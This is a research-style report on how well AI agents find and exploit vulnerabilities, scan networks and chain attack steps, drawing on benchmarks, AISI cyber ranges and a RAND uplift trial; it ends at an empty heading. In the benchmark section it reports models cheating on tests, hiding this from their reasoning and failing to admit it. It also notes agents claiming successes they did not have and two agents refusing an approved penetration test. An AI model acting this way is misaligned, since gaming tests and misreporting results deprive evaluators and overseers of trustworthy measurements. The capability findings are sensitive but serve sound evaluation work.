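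Google's analysts suggest that most of the growth in exploited flaws comes from known vulnerabilities rather than zero-days, and their figures narrowly support this. The monthly average of exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 to 17.6, while zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, known vulnerabilities account for roughly 4 of the 7 additional flaws a month.

The analysts are cautious about the cause, writing that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and disclosures and quickly build exploits. The benchmark results make this plausible, but the counts don't show which tools attackers used.

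Google's most striking example has the same problem. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven days. The case shows that AI can find flaws attackers want and that attackers respond quickly, but not that they used AI to do so. Before agents existed, skilled people could already exploit valuable flaws within days.

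Attackers have so far exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as other flaws. Poireault reports that they had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3%. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of serious new flaws doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. But between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, confirmed exploitation fell slightly while disclosures doubled.

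The best evidence of AI's role would come from attacks in which investigators could see the attacker's tools. Microsoft has observed some intrusions coordinated by AI systems, though it says the volume of such activity remains low. The attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known vulnerabilities. AI has clearly added to the supply of known vulnerabilities. It has probably also affected the speed of attacks, but that effect has not been measured.

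### Exploits that do not work

People also use models to produce many exploits that do not work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and its coverage of flaws in the year they were disclosed rose 16.5% from the year before. It attributes much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading.

The growth continued in 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff review public exploits before adding them to the company's database. By mid-August, they had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, 87% of the total for all of 2025. They accepted about 45% of the GitHub exploits they reviewed in 2026, down from about 51% in earlier years.

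The most common reason for rejecting an entry on GitHub was that it contained no exploit. Many such entries were AI-written summaries or empty placeholders, and others only checked whether a flaw was present. The next most common group was AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but did not work. Peterson thinks people publish these fakes to gain attention, improve a CV or spread disinformation. Some other rejected entries were malicious and could harm anyone who ran them.

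Fake exploits make it harder to tell which flaws are dangerous. Peterson warns that many commercial security products treat any exploit on GitHub as a sign of risk, without checking that it works. A company that relies on such a product may rush to patch a flaw nobody can yet exploit and leave a more urgent one for later. Attackers or their agents may also waste attempts on code copied from a fake.

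But VulnCheck's acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well agents write exploits. Many of the people posting fakes probably never tested them, whereas an agent with a copy of the target can run its code, see it fail and try again. In the Illinois study, that process produced working exploits for most of the flaws, though most individual attempts failed.

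## How well do agents scan networks and find misconfigurations?

Attackers have to find a vulnerable machine before they can exploit it. Agents do this well when given a single target, but their results are more mixed on large networks, where they also have to choose where to look. In a test on a live university network, the best agent beat nine of ten professionals, but about a third of the agents' reports were false or duplicates.

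### What scanning involves

A network scan first finds which addresses belong to working machines. It then lists the services each machine offers, such as a website, a shared folder or a remote login, and identifies the software behind them where possible. Checking for misconfigurations means trying those services, for example to see whether a shared folder opens without a login.

Ordinary scanners already do most of the work of scanning networks and finding misconfigurations cheaply, and agents run the same scanners. Agents can add some judgement about the results. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks* that conventional scanners do not read through the text files they find, a job that human testers find tedious but often worthwhile. Their agent noticed the password in a script from a shared folder whenever it examined the script, but it failed to recognise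 another password that appeared only as an ordinary word in a message between two users.

### Why a network is harder than one machine

Many early tests gave the agent a single machine and a clear goal, gaining administrator rights, and the agent could easily check whether it had succeeded. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that researchers have built more specialised systems for this task than for company networks, partly because success is precisely defined. One of these systems succeeds 95.8% of the time on Linux machines.

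A real network may have thousands of machines, most of them no use to an attacker. An instruction to find weaknesses has no clear end point, so the agent has to decide which results to pursue and when to stop. It must also judge for itself whether it has gained access, because there is no hidden string to confirm success.

### Ten professionals and several agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested professionals and agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The ten professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and agents worked from the same kind of computer and had accounts with student-level access.

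The team also built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each weakness before reporting it. Up to eight of these agents ran at once in the study. The team tested one version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the team scored only the first ten hours.

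| Place | Participant | Weaknesses reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 | 100% | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 | 83–100% | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3–4 | 75–100% | 25.4–26.4 |
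| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a scaffold from earlier research. Three other agents found nothing. Anthropic's Claude Code and a scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early in its reconnaissance.

The score combined the severity of each weakness with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. It therefore gave less credit for the routine findings that matter most here, whereas normal penetration testing favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit. But the ranking does not depend heavily on the formula. Ranked by number of valid findings alone, ARTEMIS with mixed models would have come third, and the GPT-5 version would have tied for seventh.

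The scaffold made a large difference to GPT-5's ranking, which was seventh with ARTEMIS, eleventh with Codex and last with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap Lin and colleagues put down to chance. ARTEMIS therefore seems to have helped mainly with organising a long job on a large network. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, and both mostly reported things a scanner would find.

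Incalmo's failure also shows that success on a small network may be weak evidence of success on a large one. Anthropic reports that models using Incalmo carried out multistage attacks in nine of ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines. The researchers told the models the goal in those tests. Lin and colleagues attribute Incalmo's stall on the live network to its rigid task plan.

#### False alarms and cost

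The professionals made 71 reports in total, and 69 were valid. The five agents in the ranking made 41, and about 27 were valid. In one false alarm, the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen immediately.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run and the mixed version $59. Lin and colleagues compare the lower figure with $60 an hour for a professional. However, the $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its reports were wrong or repetitive. The mixed version came second but cost about as much as a professional. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents throughout the test in case they caused damage.

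#### What people found and agents missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device with a graphical control page. ARTEMIS could not use the page properly, so it searched for known problems with the device, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep working on a weakness to see what further access it would give them.

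People also found a mail server that let anyone send properly signed messages and two website flaws, one of which exposed login details. To test whether ARTEMIS could find these, the team gave the GPT-5 version hints about the three flaws and the remote-access device. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. Across the five hint levels, it found each of the four at least once.

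Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Koyalwar found the opposite on practice websites, where agents that failed had usually identified the flaw. This difference makes sense because a practice website gives an agent far fewer places to look. But Lin's team ran each hint only once, so those trials are weak evidence about any particular flaw.

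Agents also had some advantages over the professionals. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server-management system that no professional got into. Modern browsers would not load the system's page, but ARTEMIS did not need a browser. ARTEMIS also assigned an agent to each interesting scan result as soon as it appeared, while the professional who came third noted a promising directory server to investigate later and never went back to it.

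The study was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and ten people are too few for a meaningful statistical test. The winner had studied the public part of the network extensively before receiving the test computer. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the ranking is little evidence of whether an agent could do the same work undetected.

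### A simulated company network

Happe and Cito studied a later stage of an attack. They assumed that the attacker had already reached a company's internal network and tested whether an agent could take over user accounts there. Their target was a public training network with five servers, simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses. Its three domains were groups of accounts and machines under central control.

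The averages below, from *LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2026), cover six runs of up to two hours for each choice of model. A lead is a specific weakness that the agent noted but had not yet exploited.

| Model | Cost per run | Accounts taken over per run | Accounts nearly taken over | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | $23.28 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 6.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.70 | 0.83 | 2.16 | 5.50 |
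| GPT-4o | $2.59 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.26 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3 | $1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The best results came when o1, a model trained to reason at length, planned the attack and GPT-4o carried it out. Every run with this pair compromised at least one account, and two runs compromised three, even though 35.9% of the pair's commands were invalid, often because a value was missing or badly formatted. The agent could usually read the error and try again, but some errors looked like network problems and misled it.

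Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account for this pair, the mean of the six runs' averages. Total spending divided by all 11 takeovers is about $12.60, but several runs took over the same accounts, and total spending divided by the five different accounts is about $28. These figures are low compared with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge, although the comparison does not show what a professional would have found in the same two hours.

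Newer models have done better than these results. In December 2025, Happe ran an improved version of the scaffold with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and it took full control of two of the three domains for about one to two euros. By April 2026, the agent reliably took over one or two domains for less than two euros, according to netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a blog series that Happe writes for an Austrian research funder.

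The scaffold changed along with the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone. Happe also warned that the December version might be too closely fitted to this one network. The network and guides to attacking it are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this in the original study, such as an agent using a password it had no way of knowing, and found none.

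Agents may still be unreliable elsewhere. An earlier netidee post, from March 2026, describes agents that succeed on one run and fail completely on the next against the same target. Happe considers this inconsistency one of the most important open problems because professional testers need dependable results.

### One target or a whole domain

Neither of these studies isolates the effect of having to choose a target. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* comes closer. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, worked with the cloud security company Wiz to build ten websites based on real break-ins. Several had simple misconfigurations, such as a database or folder left open to the internet. Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these sites in the second half of 2025.

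When each agent attacked one website at a time, all three models solved the same nine websites. Six cost less than $1 per success, including failed runs, and the other three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, between 30% and 60% of runs succeeded, so a few repeats would usually be enough to solve each one.

Irregular then gave the agents the web domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find all ten hidden strings, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. The agents often found several, but not all nine they had found before, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site testing for superficial problems and were less likely to pursue a promising lead. The human tester, by contrast, narrowed the search after noticing something interesting.

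The difference in cost is small, since a success still cost no more than $10. The drop in successes matters more, because a larger budget may not help an agent that keeps looking in the wrong places. The wide test was also easier than a real search in one respect, since agents could still confirm a success by finding a hidden string. Irregular observed that agents without such a signal report more false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

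Agents also sometimes searched too narrowly. No run solved the tenth website, which required looking for leaked passwords in the company's public code, and the agents kept attacking the website itself. In a real investigation, Wiz gave an agent three web addresses from an earlier search and asked it to find out how an intruder had got in. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed with those three addresses and found nothing. A person then searched more widely and in about five minutes found the cause, a management page with a default password.

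That comparison somewhat overstates the person's advantage, because they had watched the agent fail and so had good reason to look elsewhere. Still, the weakness was a routine misconfiguration of the kind that agents can exploit easily once they find it. Irregular attributes the failure partly to the starting information, which the agent treated as the limits of its search.

### What false alarms cost

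Suppose each version of ARTEMIS reports 100 weaknesses and a professional paid $60 an hour spends an hour checking each one. The running costs below assume the agents keep reporting at the study's rate of 11 reports in ten hours.

| | ARTEMIS with mixed models | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports out of 100 | 82 | 55 |
| Hours spent on invalid reports | 18 | 45 |
| Hours of checking per real weakness | 1.2 | 1.8 |
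| Cost of running the agent | About $5,400 | About $1,700 |
| Cost of checking | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost per real weakness | About $140 | About $140 |

The cheaper agent costs less than a third as much to run, but checking its extra invalid reports uses up the whole saving if each check takes an hour. The more accurate agent would be better value only if checks took longer. The invalid-report rates come from only 11 reports per agent, so the example shows how running and checking costs interact but is not a reliable price comparison.

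An attacker who needs only one way in does not have to do all this checking and can let the agent try each weakness until one works. False alarms still waste an attacker's time, and failed attempts may lock accounts or alert the defenders. A company that uses agents to test its own network has more checking to do, because it has to examine every report before deciding what to repair.

Running an agent several times can uncover more weaknesses, but it can also add false alarms. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the testing company Ethiack, tried several agents on three practice web applications with 108 known weaknesses in *From Controlled to the Wild*. No agent found them all in a single run. Combining the results of three runs nearly doubled the share that one agent found, and its results remained fairly accurate. Another agent added so many false alarms over three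 runs that its accuracy fell markedly.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best overall in that study, and 81.24% of its reports were correct. Conde and colleagues warn that even this rate could produce many false alarms in large-scale use. They also note that some apparent false alarms may be real weaknesses missing from the experts' list, so they recommend that people regularly review the unmatched reports.

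### What newer models have probably changed

The ARTEMIS and Irregular tests used models from 2025, so their success rates and prices are probably out of date. Irregular says that models released after its tests are more capable and more autonomous. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers network mapping but uses different tasks, so it does not update the comparison between one target and many. Agents may also have less trouble now with the graphical pages that ARTEMIS found difficult, since Lin and colleagues expected agents that can operate a computer screen to overcome many such obstacles.

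There is less reason to think that newer models have solved coverage and false alarms. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) used the same training network as Happe and Cito. Without a specialised scaffold, three recent Claude Opus models covered only 21% to 54% of the attack paths, while models inside dos Santos's scaffold covered at least 96%. The Opus models without the scaffold also produced 3.2 times more false positives. The scaffold was made for this kind of network, so its advantage would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar one.

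The low coverage is compatible with Happe's success in taking over whole domains, because an attacker needs only one working path, while a tester is supposed to find them all. Even one path can be hard to find on a network that the agent's designers did not prepare for. In a trial that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, an agent working alone failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

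## How long a chain of steps can agents complete unaided?

A full attack links many steps, such as exploiting a flaw or finding a misconfiguration, and most depend on earlier ones. For example, an attacker must get into a machine before searching it. In early 2026, the best agents stalled partway through a simulated attack of 32 steps. By December, two models could take over a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed, though nobody was defending either network.

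### Why reliable steps do not make a reliable attack

If an attack has n steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, then the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 32-step attack about 19% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it about 72% of the time. That gain of four percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it almost quadruples the success rate of the whole attack. Progress on long attacks can therefore look sudden even when the agent's skill at each step improves gradually.

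Real agents can retry failed steps, which greatly changes the result. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps if the agent may attempt each step once, twice or three times.

| Reliability of one attempt | One attempt per step | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

In long attacks, recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. If attempts are independent, an agent that fails 20% of the time but can try a step three times is more likely to complete it than one that fails 1% of the time and cannot retry.

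The table assumes that the agent notices each failure, that the failure leaves the target unchanged, and that the next attempt is as likely to work as the first. Agents sometimes report successes they did not have, which breaks the first assumption, and a locked account breaks the second. The third is probably the least realistic, because an agent that has misunderstood something tends to repeat its mistake. Koyalwar observed one sending 24 requests in a row to the wrong address. In the extreme case, an agent performs 31 of 32 steps perfectly and cannot do the remaining one. Its average reliability is 97% per step, but it never completes the attack, however often it tries.

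An attacker can also restart the whole attack. If 30% of runs succeed and the runs are independent, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success.

In late 2025, most agents still failed to complete long chains of steps. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models that usually chose correct commands but had trouble keeping to a plan over thousands of actions, remembering the network's layout and changing course after a dead end. These are mostly failures to recover, and better performance on single steps would not necessarily fix them.

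### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Steps are an awkward unit because one may take a minute and another a day. Researchers therefore often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that first used it for software engineering. Researchers give an agent many tasks, record how long each takes a skilled person, and fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

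$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so P(t) is 50%.

If an agent has a horizon of 3 hours at 50% reliability and, for illustration, a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, its chance of completing a 6-hour task, which is one doubling longer, is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. A 45-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. The agent's horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only about 45 minutes.

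The hours measure how long a person takes, and the agent may finish much faster or slower. A long task may also involve few steps, since a single difficult puzzle can take an expert all day.

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to five sets of attack tasks in mid-2025. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 5 months. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, later listed weaknesses in this work, including that it used a single attempt per task and relied on estimated human times.

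Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study in 2026 that involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon grows a little more than fourfold each year. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours.

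Three hours is 30 times Peters's 6 minutes, but most of that gap must come from differences in measurement, because on Lyptus's trend the best models of mid-2025 would already have had a horizon of about an hour. The two studies roughly agree on how fast the horizon is growing but disagree widely on how long it is, so the doubling time is the more reliable result.

The three-hour figure also depends on how much computing the agent may use, which researchers usually limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens per task to ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

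The 10.5-hour figure is rough for two reasons. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from a second chance rather than a larger budget. The longest task in the summary's list of benchmarks takes a person 6.8 hours, so the estimate is also longer than any task the agent attempted. The summary limits the findings to bounded tasks with a checkable result, which excludes much of a real operation.

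### When the longest tasks became too easy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes its own estimates using a stricter threshold, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

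Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI had six tasks that would take an expert eight to twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Estimating a model's time horizon requires enough failures to show where its success rate falls as tasks get longer. These models failed almost none of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer tell how far their horizons extended or whether the trend had permanently steepened. For runs without the token limit, it could not calculate horizons at all. The published doubling times therefore describe progress up to early 2026 and give only a lower bound on later progress.

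The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the six longest tasks, which most affect the estimates for the strongest models.

### A simulated attack of 32 steps

AISI tests chains more directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or measuring multi-step attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines and a planned attack route of 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the route includes exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI estimates that an expert would need about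 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts.

The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step were equally difficult, a 30% success rate would imply an average of only about 12 for the unsuccessful runs. The model seems to have completed the first half of the steps fairly reliably and then reached a few harder ones. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits an agent that recovers from ordinary errors and fails at particular steps.

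AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved it in 3. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The newer version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are stronger evidence of improvement. This range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version never completed it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version's failures show little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to it.

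#### What more computing buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on the ranges. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have gone further with a larger budget. An operator can get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without learning anything about hacking.

A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were cheaper. AISI put the same run at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

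An inexpensive run has little value if the agent stalls partway. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. AISI could not tell whether the open models lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters because an attacker might get past a single difficult step with human help, but would have to supervise an agent that keeps losing its plan.

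Comparing prices is more useful on AISI's shorter tasks, where the open models held up better. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones has a planned route of weaknesses placed by its designers, but AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines and many of the protections that specialists recommend. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must gain administrator control of the research systems.

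AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. It had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. The times and costs below are medians from AISI's technical report, as cited in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
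| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a technical fault. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

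The best agents can now complete long chains of steps on a network of this size, though twelve successes in twelve runs would still be consistent with a true success rate of about three in four. The contrast with the 30% to 60% rates on The Last Ones is still large, especially since Zero Energy is the harder range. Zorz quotes AISI's account that the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. Irregular had found this kind of recovery from failure lacking a year earlier.

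AISI also credits the models with original security research, which goes beyond routine work and which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. An agent that can devise a new technique when known ones fail can presumably also chain known ones together, but Zero Energy does not measure how cheaply or reliably it would do so on an ordinary, poorly maintained network.

The conditions favoured the models. A configuration mistake gave them more initial internal access than AISI intended. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so these advantages alone did not make the range easy, but AISI has not measured how much they contributed.

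#### The British government's warning

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, had helped review the range's design. It responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies quotes the agency's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's security standards. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

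Many real networks have weaker protections than Zero Energy, which makes some successful attacks plausible. But they are also larger and more varied, so an agent would have more trouble deciding where to look, as on Lin and colleagues' university network.

The NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It recommends taking unnecessary systems off the internet and patching the rest within hours rather than days.

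It also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. That forecast is based on AISI's measurements of how long open models take to match the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newest of the models came out in November 2026, so the same delay would give a date between March and June 2027. But AISI measured the delay using open models that matched closed ones from before the large jumps of April 2026, and it warned that later open models might not make those jumps after the same delay.

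### Targets that do not respond

None of these ranges had people watching for an attack. The Last Ones had no defensive tools either, and AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody investigated what the protection detected or shut the intruder out.

On an undefended range, an agent can retry with little penalty, since a failed attempt uses only time and tokens. On a monitored network, each failure can also give the attacker away, so the retries that make an 80% reliable agent effective over 32 steps become risky. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which retested the research organisation RAND's own challenges with agents, also calls for tests against active defenders because the simpler settings have become too easy for agents.

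### Saturated challenges and remembered answers

For several years, capture-the-flag challenges were the main way to measure agents' attack skills, but many are now too easy to separate the best models. Irregular reports that the top score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. No model could solve an expert-level challenge in AISI's collection before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

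Part of such a rise may come from models' familiarity with the tasks, as with the published vulnerabilities in other benchmarks, so Irregular keeps a private set. Success on its hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, which suggests that most of the improvement did not come from familiarity. The 60% is an average over the leading models of the time, and Irregular changed the scaffolds as well as the models, so we can't tell from it how much the models themselves improved.

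Another way to test for familiarity is to compare old challenges with new ones. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several answers came from published solutions.

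### Flags reached by another route

Milner and colleagues also checked how often agents found the hidden string, or flag, by actually carrying out an attack. They ran six recent models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, spending no more than $3 per attempt, and reconstructed what the agent did in each run that produced a correct flag.

Of the 1,056 flags, 72.9% came after an attack the agent had visibly carried out. Another 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers judged sound, as when an agent works out a code without running anything. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In one run, the agent could not connect to its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. In another, it failed to download the program it was meant to examine, described the challenge as well known and produced the flag anyway.

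Such cases of memory or looking things up were rare, at 17 flags. In 151 others, the challenge exposed the flag somewhere the agent could read it. The low count of 17 does not show how much familiarity helps, because a model might remember the method from a published solution and then actually carry out the attack, which would count as a genuine success.

Requiring evidence of an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. The drop varied much more by benchmark than by model. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags of the four benchmarks, at 31%, and the lowest share was 8.6%. The rise in Cybench scores from 10% to 82% is therefore an unreliable measure of attack skill, but Irregular's 31% cannot be used to correct the 82% because it comes from other models and scaffolds.

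Some agents break the rules of the test. According to the American standards agency NIST, an agent that can run code can reach a goal in many ways that the test's designers did not foresee. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task or that the rules forbid, and every model it has checked for this tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their visible reasoning.

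Some of these shortcuts would also work against a real target. Evaluators have to read what the agent did to tell which ones, and this is slow when a single run lasts 15 hours and uses 73 million tokens.

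## Can people without training now carry out attacks?

Untrained people can probably now break into some poorly protected systems. In a randomised trial that began in September 2025, chatbots gave novices little measurable help. A few months later, an agent solved the same challenges with almost no help from its operators. But no novices took part in the second test, and someone still has to install the agent, give it a target and decide what to do with the result. Tests of agents working alone do not measure whether a person who knows nothing about hacking can do this.

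### A trial with chatbots

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results from having access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND to measure it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave half of them access to AI and put the rest in control groups without it.

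The participants who had AI used it as a chatbot. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND reported results separately for novices and for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

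Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without improving their work throughout the chain. These two effects are hard to separate because participants knew whether they had AI, and people who expect help may try for longer.

### What an insignificant result shows

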